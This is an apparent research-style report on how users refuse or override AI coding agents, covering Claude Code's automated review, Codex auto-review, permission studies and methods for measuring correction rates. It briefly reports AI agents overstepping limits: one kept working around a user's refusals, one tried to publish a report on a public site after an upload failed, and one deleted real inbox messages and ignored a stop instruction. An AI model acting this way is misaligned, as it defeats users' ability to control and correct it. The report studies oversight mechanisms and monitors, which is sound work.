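The shortcuts matter less in Claude Code than they used to. It now starts most interactive sessions in automated review. Users who want to approve most edits and commands themselves have to choose manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. When automated review is on, Claude Code also sets aside the broadest standing rules.

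### Refusals that do not hold

Even when a user correctly refuses a request, the agent may find another way to proceed. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several requests from an agent that was helping to find a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the user felt that it had found a way around the refusals.

When a user refuses a command, she often wants the agent to try another route. If she doesn't let it open a file of passwords, she may be glad to see it finish the task without them. But she may have meant that the agent shouldn't do anything that requires a password. The agent can't tell which she meant from a "No" to one command, so it may obey the refusal literally and still do what she was trying to prevent.

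Standing rules have a similar weakness. A rule that blocks a command in Claude Code matches the command's text, so it can miss the same action written another way. Anthropic's documentation warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary and recommends restricting what the agent can reach instead.

The overridden thermostats in Delaware went back to their default within days, and a student could see this on the wall, but a coding agent's user may have to search through a long record of its actions to find out that a refusal didn't hold. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited those actions. If many refusals fail this way, the correction rate is lower than the refusal rate, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

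### How far attention stretches

A rough breakdown of the correction rate suggests that most dangerous commands got past Anthropic's testers because the testers didn't recognise the danger. Every tester could see the "No" option, so they probably knew how to refuse. If 90% of the testers who recognised the danger refused, only about 15% of all testers recognised it. Even if just half of those who recognised it refused, only 27% of all testers recognised it.

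Unwillingness to refuse can be the bigger problem only if at least 57% of testers recognised the danger and about three quarters of those approved the command anyway. Some may have approved it because nothing of theirs was at risk. But the effort of pressing a key or giving the agent a new instruction probably didn't deter so many people from refusing. More likely, most of those who approved the command didn't notice the danger or didn't understand what the command would do. The study can't separate these two explanations, although the results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that understanding matters a good deal.

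Adding more prompts could therefore lead the user to catch fewer dangerous commands. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, dangerous commands are equally likely at any point, and the user catches 17% of those in the first 50 prompts and 5% of those in the rest. She catches 11% overall. Now suppose the agent asks only about the 50 riskiest actions, and these include 90% of the dangerous commands. She catches 17% of those, or about 15% of all the dangerous commands, even though she never sees a tenth of them. She catches more with the shorter list as long as it includes at least two thirds of the dangerous commands.

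This assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline in Anthropic's study, which is plausible but unproven. Even under that assumption, cutting prompts alone would help little, because a user who was fresh for every dangerous command would still approve 83% of them.

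## Plans, standing rules and automated review in place of prompts

Besides pressing "No" at a permission prompt, a user can refuse an agent's actions by sending back its plan, writing rules in advance, leaving the decisions to automated review, stopping the agent while it works, or undoing its work later. She can generally correct less if she acts later.

| Way to refuse | When the user makes the effort | What she needs to know | What she can still correct |
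| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejecting a plan | Before the work starts | Whether the approach makes sense | Anything the plan mentions |
| Writing a standing rule | Once, in advance | Which kinds of action she will never want | Every later action the rule covers |
| Overruling automated review | When it blocks something she wants | Why it blocked the action and how to approve it | Blocked actions, but not those it let through |
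| Interrupting | While the agent works | What the agent is doing at that moment | Steps the agent has not taken yet |
| Undoing | Afterwards | What changed, and what was there before | Reversible changes only |

### Approving a plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes, but normally can't edit the user's code until she approves. According to Anthropic's documentation, she can approve the plan and let automated review check the work, approve it and check each edit herself, or keep planning and explain what to change. She can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it, which may be quicker than explaining.

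Users reject plans far more often than commands, but a plan describes an approach without specifying the commands that will carry it out. A plan to delete old test files may be sensible, and the agent could still delete the wrong folder. The commands therefore still need checking, and under the first answer on the list, automated review does this.

A user can also approve a plan by accident. Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, but pressing it while the approval question is open approves the plan. A user who wants to leave plan mode at that point has to press Esc first.

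### Four rules for a simulated day

A standing rule saves effort if it settles many later decisions. In an August 2026 experiment, Yan tested whether people write such rules. One of the three groups, described in the previous section, approved or refused 18 actions one by one. All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping, in which 11 actions were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

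In the second group, an AI model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | A prompt for every action | A model refers some actions to the user | Four standing rules |
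| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group with a prompt for every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). It was about 14 points lower than the second group's, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added some people to the rules group later without random assignment, though the results were similar without them.

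The rules settled few actions without a prompt, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Those rules sent 199 overreaching actions back to participants, who approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let only 15 overreaching actions run, and "never" rules blocked 31.

The 133 approved actions alone were 54% of all the overreaching actions in the rules group, whereas people with a prompt for every action approved 40%. The result therefore can't be explained by the most cautious people choosing "never" and leaving only relaxed people to answer prompts. Perhaps someone who has just chosen "ask" feels she has already been careful. Yan's data can't be used to test this, but the participants' sense of control did not differ reliably between the groups, so those who wrote rules probably didn't realise how much they were letting through.

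People had good reasons to choose "ask". A "never" rule on spending would have stopped the agent from booking an airport ride the user had requested, while "allow" would have let it buy a $25 lounge pass she hadn't requested. Private information posed no such conflict, because the agent never needed any. But 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for it, presumably because they couldn't know what would come up.

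Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on a user's answers, such as allowing messages to one recipient but still asking about new recipients. The user would have to confirm each rule, which partly addresses Salerno and colleagues' concern about treating repeated approval as a lasting preference.

The time saved in the experiment was small and uncertain, but rules should save more over a longer period. Participants who were prompted for every action spent about eight seconds on each prompt. If the rules group spent as long on each of theirs, their 10.9 prompts took about 86 seconds and writing the rules took about 43. On a second day like the first, the rules would already be written, and they would save nearly a minute. They would also approve more actions they hadn't asked for.

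### Making a refusal last

Claude Code offers several ways to refuse an action in advance, and some last longer than others. A user can tell the agent "don't push", meaning that it shouldn't upload her changes to the shared copy of the project. Automated review then blocks such uploads until she lifts the restriction. But the software doesn't store the restriction as a rule, so it can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written "deny" rule for any restriction that must hold. These rules apply in every mode, even when prompts are off.

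In one case, Claude Code lets the user make a refusal permanent. Under automated review, the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project folder, the user can refuse once or block all such reads from then on. Blocking them takes no more effort than refusing once, but reversing the block is harder, because she has to remove the setting from every file that contains it and restart any open sessions.

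### Prompts that describe consequences

Because people so often choose "ask", the content of the prompts still matters. In the November 2026 study by Hossain and colleagues, the best display had a sentence directly above the buttons describing the action's overall effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoices and would now send it to the auditor. The sentence didn't indicate whether this broke the user's instructions.

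When the problem depended on a chain of steps, participants with this display still approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions, as many as people who saw the same facts in a plain log. They also found the task more demanding, scoring 43 on a workload questionnaire, compared with 27 for people who saw only a short description.

The software that produced these sentences could also block actions without asking anybody. In a separate test, it detected 89% of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues tested people on different cases, so the detection rates aren't directly comparable. Blocking whatever the software flagged or couldn't trace cut the share of attacks that caused harm from 43% to 5% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. The software also needs an instruction to check against, such as "summary totals only". The user would then need to state her limits clearly once, at the start of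 each task.

### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that Claude Code still asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Automated review began as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing prompts "purposefully conservative" and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. In late October it said that most Claude apps would follow within a week. Recent versions of Claude Code start with automated review on for every plan, at least in interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Exceptions include organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

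With manual approval, a risky action runs only if the user allows it, while automated review lets it run unless the reviewing model blocks it. This resembles the switch from voluntary to automatic enrolment in a savings plan, so widespread use of automated review won't show that users prefer it. The choices of users who had already picked another setting would be more informative, because Claude Code asks many of them once whether they want to switch.

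Anthropic's main argument for the change is that automated review caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did. It also gives examples from its staff's use of Claude Code. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Automated review blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. The user might easily have approved it at a prompt, since the new destination may have looked like a minor technical detail.

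Users are far more likely to correct automated review when it blocks a harmless action than when it allows a harmful one. The user usually gets a notification when an action is blocked and can object, but nothing alerts her to a harmful action that was allowed, and she may find out only from the damage. User complaints would therefore push Anthropic to make the review more lenient, even if its more serious mistakes were the actions it allowed.

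### Returning to manual approval

A user can leave automated review by pressing Shift+Tab, but only for the current session. To start every session with manual approval, she has to add a line to a settings file, according to Anthropic's documentation.

Making the choice permanent also requires some knowledge of the settings. The official value for manual approval is "default", even though manual approval is no longer the default in most sessions. The value "manual" also works. A project's settings can override the user's, and the VS Code extension chooses its starting mode differently. An administrator can fix a starting mode for a whole organisation or turn off automated review.

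Switching from prompts to automated review is easier than switching back, because a user who is tired of prompts sees the option to switch on most prompts for commands. Under automated review, she gets no regular offer to return to prompts. Claude Code announces the new default with a notice, which a terminal shows only once.

### Getting a blocked action through

When automated review blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way or asks the user. If the user wants the original action, she can approve it from a list of recently blocked actions, and the agent may then try it again. She can also approve it in the conversation, but she has to be specific. For example, "you can force-push" isn't enough to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared project. She has to name the branch (the line of work) that the agent would overwrite.

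A user's approval in the conversation normally covers a single action. For some blocks it isn't enough, and the user has to switch to manual approval or run the command herself. If automated review blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to showing prompts.

Requiring users to name the danger seems a good use of friction. It takes a few more words than "yes", and a user who doesn't understand the risk will have trouble writing them. So it should deter confused approvals more than informed ones, unlike a delay or an extra click, which burdens both equally. But a user could copy the details from the agent's explanation without understanding them, and Anthropic gives no figures on how often people approve blocked actions or regret doing so.

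### Codex keeps the user as the first reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also offers automated review but has it off by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can normally read and edit files and run commands within the project folder, without internet access. It asks the user before going beyond these limits. The user can instead have a second model review those requests, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains.

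| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reviews risky actions at first | A second AI model, in most interactive sessions | The user |
| How to change this | Press Shift+Tab for one session, or edit a settings file for all | In the desktop app, enable automated review in the settings, then select it from a menu |
| How to overrule a block | Approve it from a list, or name the exact action in the conversation | Choose it from a list for a single retry, which the reviewing model can refuse again |
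| After repeated blocks | Prompts return after three in a row or 20 in a session | The agent stops after three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Users therefore have to act to get more prompts in Claude Code and to get fewer in Codex. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") recommended starting with manual approval for most tasks. Enabling automated review in the desktop app's settings only adds it to the menu, where the user must then select it.

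OpenAI's researchers share Anthropic's concern about prompts. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent prompts lead users to turn off the agent's limits, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the limits and needed no review. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each have prompted the user. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. After these refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

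Much of the reduction in prompts thus came from the limits, before any review took place. A user who keeps manual approval in Codex may face far fewer prompts than if it asked about every command, which makes it easier to leave her in charge. The number depends on the work and how tightly she sets the limits.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewing model approved 99.1% of real requests. They compared its decisions with users' approvals and treat the result as a sign that it rarely gets in the way. Users approve nearly everything, so agreeing with them is weak evidence of good judgement. The model also refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings, which is better evidence. That refusal rate is close to the 89% that Anthropic reported, although the tests were different.

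OpenClaw, another AI agent, combines all three kinds of decision. According to its documentation, in "auto" mode, actions on a list of permitted commands run immediately and a second model reviews the rest. OpenClaw asks a person only if that model can't safely approve the action. The user can also choose to answer the questions herself or turn the checks off.

### Permission settings that mislead users

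Some agents leave users unsure whether their settings apply. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial agents tended towards either frequent prompts or automatic decisions that users could barely see or control.

The Claude chatbot, for example, let users mark an action as "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner chose this setting for creating email drafts, but Claude sometimes created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm because nobody receives it, but the failure is worrying because a user who looked at the settings page would have believed the setting was in force and had no reason to check.

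In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work on a computer, new sessions started without access to a user's folders, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and kept whatever access the user had granted. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke that access permanently within the app.

In ordinary chats, ChatGPT asked before every action covered by a permission and offered no way to approve in advance. In agent mode, where it controlled a browser on a remote computer, users couldn't set permissions at all, and it opened Gmail without the approval it needed elsewhere. OpenAI has since changed at least some of its controls, and its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes separate permission settings for each connected account.

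Researchers' proposals often don't address the same problem. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those six allow this only between sessions. Two other systems learn from a user's answers but give her no way to undo what they have learned. A permission that takes one click to grant but can't be withdrawn has very high override friction. Michael and Roesner also found that no proposal combined low effort for users, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement.

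### Interrupting an agent

When an agent runs without approvals, which is more common among experienced users, a person can prevent a mistake only by noticing it and stepping in while the agent is working.

An agent may not stop when a user tells it to. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Because an agent may not follow an instruction unless other software enforces it, users need a stop control that works whatever the agent does. They also need to know about it before anything goes wrong.

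Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. Suppose an agent is about to archive 100 emails and the user objects to five. She would have to answer 100 prompts, but with a countdown she only has to cancel five times. If she is away from her desk, however, the agent archives all 100. Because silence counts as consent, a countdown suits an agent that somebody is watching. It would do little for the research agents that, according to Anthropic, the robotics company Nuro runs overnight.

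### Undoing the work afterwards

Programmers can often undo an agent's changes because they keep earlier versions of their code. Claude Code has a mode that relies on this. The agent edits project files without asking, and the user reviews the changes later, so she can judge the result instead of guessing what a command will do. But restoring old files can't undo effects outside them, such as a sent email or a leaked password.

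Automated review reduces this risk by focusing on actions that users can't undo. According to Anthropic, it blocks actions that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. Before a command that could wipe out unsaved work, Claude Code also checks whether any such work exists and passes the result to the reviewing model.

In teams, the last chance to reject changes is often the pull request, a proposal to add finished changes to the shared code. At Nuro and Adobe, agents run under automated review and engineers receive finished pull requests to check. The engineers are interrupted less but have more to read at the end. Anthropic reports that users of automated review on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, although those who adopted it early may have been more productive anyway. If reviewers don't get more time, they may start approving pull requests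 without looking, too.

According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an approval from Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, can count towards the number a project requires before code is merged. This is off by default, and administrators decide whether to allow it. If somebody changes the code after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would. In a project that requires only one approval, turning this on could let an agent's code be merged before any person has read it.

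## How to measure override friction

Researchers have studied overrides of thermostats, savings plans, drug alerts, insurance denials and coding agents, but they have rarely measured the friction itself. The table below compares eight defaults from these studies. Its last column is an inference, because none of the studies measured all four shares that make up the correction rate.

| Default | Who overrides it | Main cost of overriding | Override rate | Independent evidence of misalignment | What probably limits correction |
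| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooler dormitory rooms, with repeated resets | Students | Doing it again after each reset | 36% of rooms that started at the coolest default | Settings in rooms without resets | Overrides don't last, and some students don't know how |
| Warmer afternoons under Eco+ | Households | Changing the temperature each time | About 5% of summer days, before the feature arrived | The temperature wedge | Little, since most homes had little to correct |
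| A randomly assigned Medicare drug plan | Members | Comparing plans | 16% at first, 45% within five years | Whether the plan covers the member's drugs | Noticing |
| Saving 12% of pay | Employees | Deciding how much to save | 75% within a year | The employer matched only contributions above 12% | Finding it worthwhile, especially for low earners |
| Monthly renewal of a subscription | Customers | Remembering it, then cancelling | About 2% a month | Cancellations when a bank card changes | Noticing |
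| Blocking a drug order after an interaction alert | Doctors | A click, or a phone call for some hard stops | About 80% | Reviews of patients' charts | Little, since mistaken overrides are the bigger problem |
| Refusing to pay for care | Patients and their doctors | Documents and waiting | 11.5% of denials in 2024 | A random audit | Knowing about appeals and finding them worthwhile |
| Running a coding agent's proposed action | Users | Working out what the action will do | 3% of prompts | Seeded errors | Noticing the danger |

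The 12% savings plan is the only row where the override rate is probably close to the correction rate, because that default was wrong for nearly everyone. In the other rows, a low override rate could mean that the default suits people or that they have trouble changing it. Moynihan makes a similar point about government benefits in *Counting the time tax*. Low take-up of a valuable benefit suggests that applying is too hard, but take-up is not the same as burden.

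In most rows, the final step of an override takes little effort. People put more effort into finding out that something is wrong, deciding what they want instead, or repeating the override. Insurance appeals and hard stops are the main exceptions.

Dismissing a drug interaction alert and refusing a permission prompt both take about a second, but doctors override about 80% of the alerts while users refuse only 3% of the prompts. This is partly because many alerts are irrelevant and most commands are harmless. But overriding an alert also lets a doctor continue working, whereas refusing a command interrupts the user's work. A measurement should therefore include the time and effort required to accept the default as well as to override it.

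To get results that are comparable between systems, researchers could take these steps:

1. List the defaults and every way to override them.
2. Measure what each way costs.
3. Find misaligned defaults without relying on overrides.
4. Vary the cost at random and see how the correction rate changes.
5. Count mistaken overrides.
6. Check whether overrides last.
7. Report the results separately for different groups of users.

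### Listing the ways to override a default

Suppose a company wants to measure override friction in an email assistant that archives messages it classifies as unimportant. A user can restore a message, tell the assistant to keep everything from that sender in the inbox, switch off archiving, or complain to the company. Restoring a message corrects one mistake, while a complaint could lead the company to change the assistant for everyone.

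The list should include steps the software doesn't record, such as asking a colleague where the archive is. It should also include people who are affected but can't override anything. If the assistant archives a job application, the applicant may never learn why nobody replied. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that people affected by an agent they didn't choose to use may have no access to its interface or records. Without a notice and some way to identify the action, they can't find the process they want to contest.

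### Adding up keystrokes

The keystroke-level model (Card, Moran and Newell, 1980) adds standard times for each small action in a routine computer task to estimate how long the task takes. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) gives the times in the first column below. The other columns apply them to two ways of overriding the email assistant.

| Action | Restoring one message | Keeping all messages from a sender |
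| --- | --- | --- |
| A moment of routine thought (1.2 seconds) | 2 | 4 |
| Pointing with the mouse (1.1 seconds) | 3 | 4 |
| Clicking (0.2 seconds) | 3 | 4 |
| Moving a hand between mouse and keyboard (0.4 seconds) | 0 | 2 |
| Typing a character (0.28 seconds) | 0 | 20 |
| Total time | 6.3 seconds | 16.4 seconds |

Restoring three messages takes 18.9 seconds, so the rule is quicker if the assistant would otherwise archive at least three wanted messages from the same sender. The company can calculate this before building either feature, because the model requires only a description of the design.

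These totals assume a user who knows where everything is. Kieras recommends separate estimates for new and experienced users. In his example of dragging a file to the trash, both make the same mouse movements, which take 3.5 seconds. But a new user stops to think seven times and an experienced user only twice. By his standard times, the task takes 11.9 seconds for the new user and 5.9 for the experienced one. (He gives 12.6 for the new user, but his figures don't add up to that.)

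The model covers only routine thinking, such as remembering a file name or finding a button. Choosing "No" at a permission prompt would take about 1.5 seconds under the model, counting one thought and one keystroke. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 to 39 seconds to decide, depending on the display, so they spent most of that time reading and working out what the agent was doing.

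Kieras suggests imagining that the user has already decided what she wants and written it on a pad. The model then covers only the time she takes to tell the computer. Researchers have to observe real people to learn how long they take to decide what they want.

### Sludge audits

Appeals and complaints can take weeks, mostly spent waiting, so counting keystrokes isn't much help. The state government of New South Wales, Australia, developed a method for such cases from Sunstein's idea of a sludge audit. *Making government easier by eliminating 'sludge'* (NSW Behavioural Insights Unit, 2021) describes its two main parts, in which staff estimate how long each step takes and what that time is worth, then rate how easy the step is for the person doing it.

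One department used the method on a scheme that gives away trees. The changes cut the time customers spent by 73%, a saving the unit valued at A$213 an order. By that valuation, each order had previously taken about A$290 worth of a customer's time.

A newer guide, the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Reducing sludge in complaint-handling* (2026), has staff map every step of the complaint process, including "invisible behaviours", and check for barriers to particular groups. After making improvements, they audit the process again to measure the effect. The guide also recommends asking outsiders to lodge a test complaint, because staff may overlook obstacles they are used to.

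An employee can be as unfamiliar with another team's process as an outsider. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*, a transcript of a 2025 talk, describes a Heritage NSW employee who tried to nominate an item for the state's heritage register. The employee found the process nearly impossible to navigate, even though their own agency ran it.

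The talk also describes ten teams that audited their complaint processes at the same time. Common steps, such as filling in the form, took some teams much longer than others. Slower teams could learn from faster ones or decide that their process needed the extra time. Companies could likewise compare how long it takes to cancel a subscription or revoke an AI agent's access.

Other governments have since tried the method. OECD's *Fixing frictions* (2024) reports that 16 governments from 14 countries carried out audits through a joint programme with New South Wales.

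Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, points out that the total time a process takes doesn't show whether it has too much friction. Two applications might each take ten hours, one because the checks are necessary and the other because the forms are badly designed. An hour is also worth different amounts to different people, so valuing it at the average wage can be badly wrong for a student, a retired person or someone caring for a child.

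Atzori proposes removing or simplifying a step if the savings in time and money exceed the loss in the quality of the results. To use this test, an agency has to decide how heavily to weigh each additional error against those savings, and it often needs an experiment to learn how many more errors the change would cause. A sludge audit also can't measure how many wrong decisions people leave uncontested.

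### Finding the errors that nobody corrected

The company with the email assistant could plant errors, audit a random sample of archived messages, or compare the assistant's choices with what the user did before.

To plant errors, the company could recruit volunteers who agree that some of their messages will be tests. The assistant might archive an invitation from a colleague who knows about the test and will follow up in person. The company knows that each test message belongs in the inbox, so it only has to check whether the volunteer restores it.

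For an audit, the assistant could show users a few randomly chosen archived messages every week, including some they had restored, and ask which belonged in the inbox. Users would have each message in front of them and wouldn't have to search for it. Their answers would therefore be a good guide to which defaults were misaligned. Suppose users review 1,000 messages with these results:

| | User had restored it | User had left it archived |
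| --- | --- | --- |
| Belonged in the inbox | 20 | 30 |
| Belonged in the archive | 19 | 931 |

The override rate is 3.9%, but the correction rate is 40%, since users restored 20 of the 50 messages that belonged in the inbox. With only 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the correction rate runs from about 26% to 54%. If the company instead planted one error for each of 1,000 volunteers, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way.

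Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. If users correct 80% of the planted errors but only about 40% of the real errors found in an audit, the planted ones are probably too obvious. Using both planted errors and an audit would let the company check its planted errors against real ones and still compare designs with a large sample.

Past behaviour is the easiest evidence to use because software can analyse it without asking anyone. The temperature wedge, for example, compares a home's temperature with the household's earlier settings. But people's wishes change. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) changed their minds while an agent was working, disagreed about what was good enough and had preferences they hadn't thought to mention.

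The answers that researchers treat as correct can also depend on a default. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* discusses a task in which an agent had to compare shipping prices. The benchmark's answer assumed that the parcel was not going to a home, because anyone shipping to a home would have had to tick an extra box. An agent that asked for the user's address could then get a price that the benchmark counted as wrong. Researchers should therefore ask the people entitled to make the decision which outcome they want, and ask some of them again later to see how often their answers change.

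### Changing the cost at random

Comparing an easy system with a hard one can't show that friction causes the difference in correction rates, because their users and errors differ too. The company could instead randomly vary how long it takes users to restore a message. It could also send a random half of each group a weekly summary of archived messages, which would help them notice errors. Suppose that people who get the summary notice 90% of the errors and the others notice 30%, that everyone knows how to restore a message and that every override lasts. The results might look like this:

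| Time to restore a message | Correction rate without summary | Correction rate with summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 seconds | 6% | 18% |
| 20 seconds | 15% | 45% |
| 6 seconds | 21% | 63% |
| 2 seconds | 24% | 72% |

Without the summary, cutting the time an override takes from 60 seconds to two raises the correction rate from 6% to 24%, so most errors still go uncorrected. With the summary, the same cut raises the rate by 54 percentage points. Adding the summary and cutting the time together raise the rate by much more than the sum of their separate effects, because those effects multiply.

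The company could plot these correction rates against friction and use each curve to estimate the rate at zero friction. Here those rates would be no higher than 30% and 90%, the shares of errors that people notice. If a real curve were nearly flat and ended at 30%, making overrides easier would lead to few extra corrections. A steep curve would mean that friction was stopping people from correcting many errors they had noticed.

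The Philadelphia warfarin trial and the Delaware resets both changed how hard it was to override a default, but neither established which individual defaults were misaligned, so their results can't provide such a curve. In a real service, it would be better to test friction below the current level, since raising it would leave some users with more errors.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a clearer permission prompt would raise the share of people who refuse a dangerous command from 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's study, to 20%. They randomly divide people between the two prompts and plant one dangerous command for each person. A common formula for the number of people in each group is:

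n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ at 0.136 and p₂ at 0.20, the formula gives 532 people per group. A slightly different version gives about 535. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, 5% significance and 80% power. The first means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the second means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. Anthropic's 1,053 testers, split in two, would have made groups of about 526, just short of the 532 needed.

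Smaller differences take many more people. Distinguishing 13.6% from 16.8%, half the previous difference, would take nearly 2,000 people in each group.

The researchers could instead plant several errors for each person, but answers from the same person tend to be similar. If each person saw five errors and the correlation between their answers was 0.25, the researchers would need 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 times as many answers. Each group would then need 1,070 answers, from 214 people instead of 535. However, someone who spots the first planted error may start looking for others.

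### Counting mistaken overrides

In the email audit, users restored 19 of the 950 messages that belonged in the archive, or 2%, but those 19 made up almost half of the 39 messages they restored. Even a low rate of mistaken overrides can produce many mistakes when most defaults are sound, so researchers should report both the percentage of sound defaults that users override and the percentage of overrides that are mistaken.

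Tests with seeded errors can reveal mistaken overrides only if they also include harmless actions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give each dangerous task in a test for coding agents a "safe twin". They used the pairs to test Caper, software that tries out a command in an isolated copy of the project before allowing or blocking it. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems compared. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins.

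The same design would work with people. One group would see a command that deletes the user's only copy of a folder, and the other an almost identical command that deletes a temporary copy. If 20% refused the first command and 19% refused the second, people would mostly be reacting to the word "delete". If only 2% refused the second, they would be telling the two apart.

### Checking that an override works

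*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes three ways an override can fail. A person may see a problem too late to stop it, try to stop the agent and fail, or be unable to repair the damage afterwards. Researchers should record these separately, because a better stop button might help with the first two but not the third.

Some stop controls don't work even when the AI model does nothing wrong. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks without using a model. None reliably prevented actions while the agent was supposed to be paused, cancelled or out of time. Five could ask for approval before an action, but in all five, a parallel branch of the agent's work could still act while the first waited. For example, while a user decided whether to approve an upload, another branch could send an email that she also wanted to stop.

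Websites can also send stop signals. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested whether agents from three companies obeyed a website's signal to stop partway through a task. OpenAI's models rarely noticed the signal, while Google's Gemini noticed it and stopped. The signal worked only if the agent cooperated, so these results don't show how well a stop button built into an app would work.

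Reversing an action may not reverse its effects. Only two of the systems, tools and designs reviewed in *When Agents Act Unwatched* clearly described recovery or rollback. For the email assistant, the company would need to check whether the restored message was still useful and whether the assistant archived the next message from the same sender.

A company should ask users whether an override did what they wanted, perhaps a day and a month later, because the system's own records aren't enough to show this. An audit at Revenue NSW, a state revenue office, found that customers thought staff were still handling complaints that the staff had already marked as resolved.

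### Separate results for different users

Suppose the email assistant has a correction rate of 60% among experienced users and 20% among new ones. If three quarters of users are experienced, the overall rate is 50%. A redesign that helps only experienced users could raise the overall rate while the rate among new users stays at 20%.

The company should also compare users with and without disabilities, and people who use the assistant in their first language with those who use it in a second. For a savings plan or an insurance appeal, income and health may be more relevant. Comparing the two designs separately in four groups, with the sample size calculated above, would take 535 × 2 × 4 = 4,280 people. A company that can't recruit that many should choose the most important groups before it sees the results.

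A system can burden people who don't use it. In the New South Wales complaint audits, some teams had to consider both the person who complained and the employee accused, such as a teacher. Making complaints easier to file can burden someone wrongly accused, and researchers would miss this if they timed only the person filing the complaint.

### How the measurements can mislead

Researchers can easily make seeded errors too obvious, and people may become suspicious if they see too many. Researchers could base the errors on real incidents, such as those in the 290 public reports Zhong and colleagues collected of coding agents misusing files. But someone had to notice these errors to report them, so they may still be easier to recognise than most.

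Some errors, such as denying a real patient treatment or hiding a real allergy, would be unethical to plant even if they were realistic. A hospital could use simulated patients instead, although doctors might take less care with them. For insurance denials, a random audit is safer and uses real cases.

Paid testers may also behave differently from ordinary users. Researchers can check this by comparing how often the two groups refuse ordinary prompts. Claude Code users refuse 3% of them, but Anthropic didn't report the figure for its testers. If the testers refused far fewer, they were probably clicking through more carelessly than real users. A similar figure would be reassuring, though it wouldn't show both groups were equally good at spotting danger.

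If a company knows which errors a test will include, it can adjust its system to pass. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that tested Claude Code's automated review for Anthropic, kept some of its simulated attacks secret. After Anthropic used the other attacks to make improvements, automated review caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Outside testers could likewise keep secret a set of seeded errors for permission prompts.

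Counting clicks is even easier to game. A company can report fewer clicks by combining five short cancellation pages into one long, confusing page. Timing first-time users would reveal the problem, provided the researchers also counted the people who gave up. If they timed only those who finished, a more confusing page could improve the average time by driving slow users away.

A single combined score can hide who faces the most friction. Suppose 1,000 people using one system each spend ten seconds overriding a default. In another system, 999 people spend no time and one spends almost three hours. The average is ten seconds in both. Researchers should therefore report the longest times and the share of people who gave up, as well as the average.

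### What recent benchmarks leave out

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test whether AI systems respond well to corrections, but none of those below measures how hard it is for a person to make one.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduced InterruptBench, which interrupts an agent partway through tasks on websites. A simulated user adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws part of the request. For example, she might ask for a product and then specify its colour while the agent is searching. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the 165 tasks when the user added a requirement, though newer models may do better.

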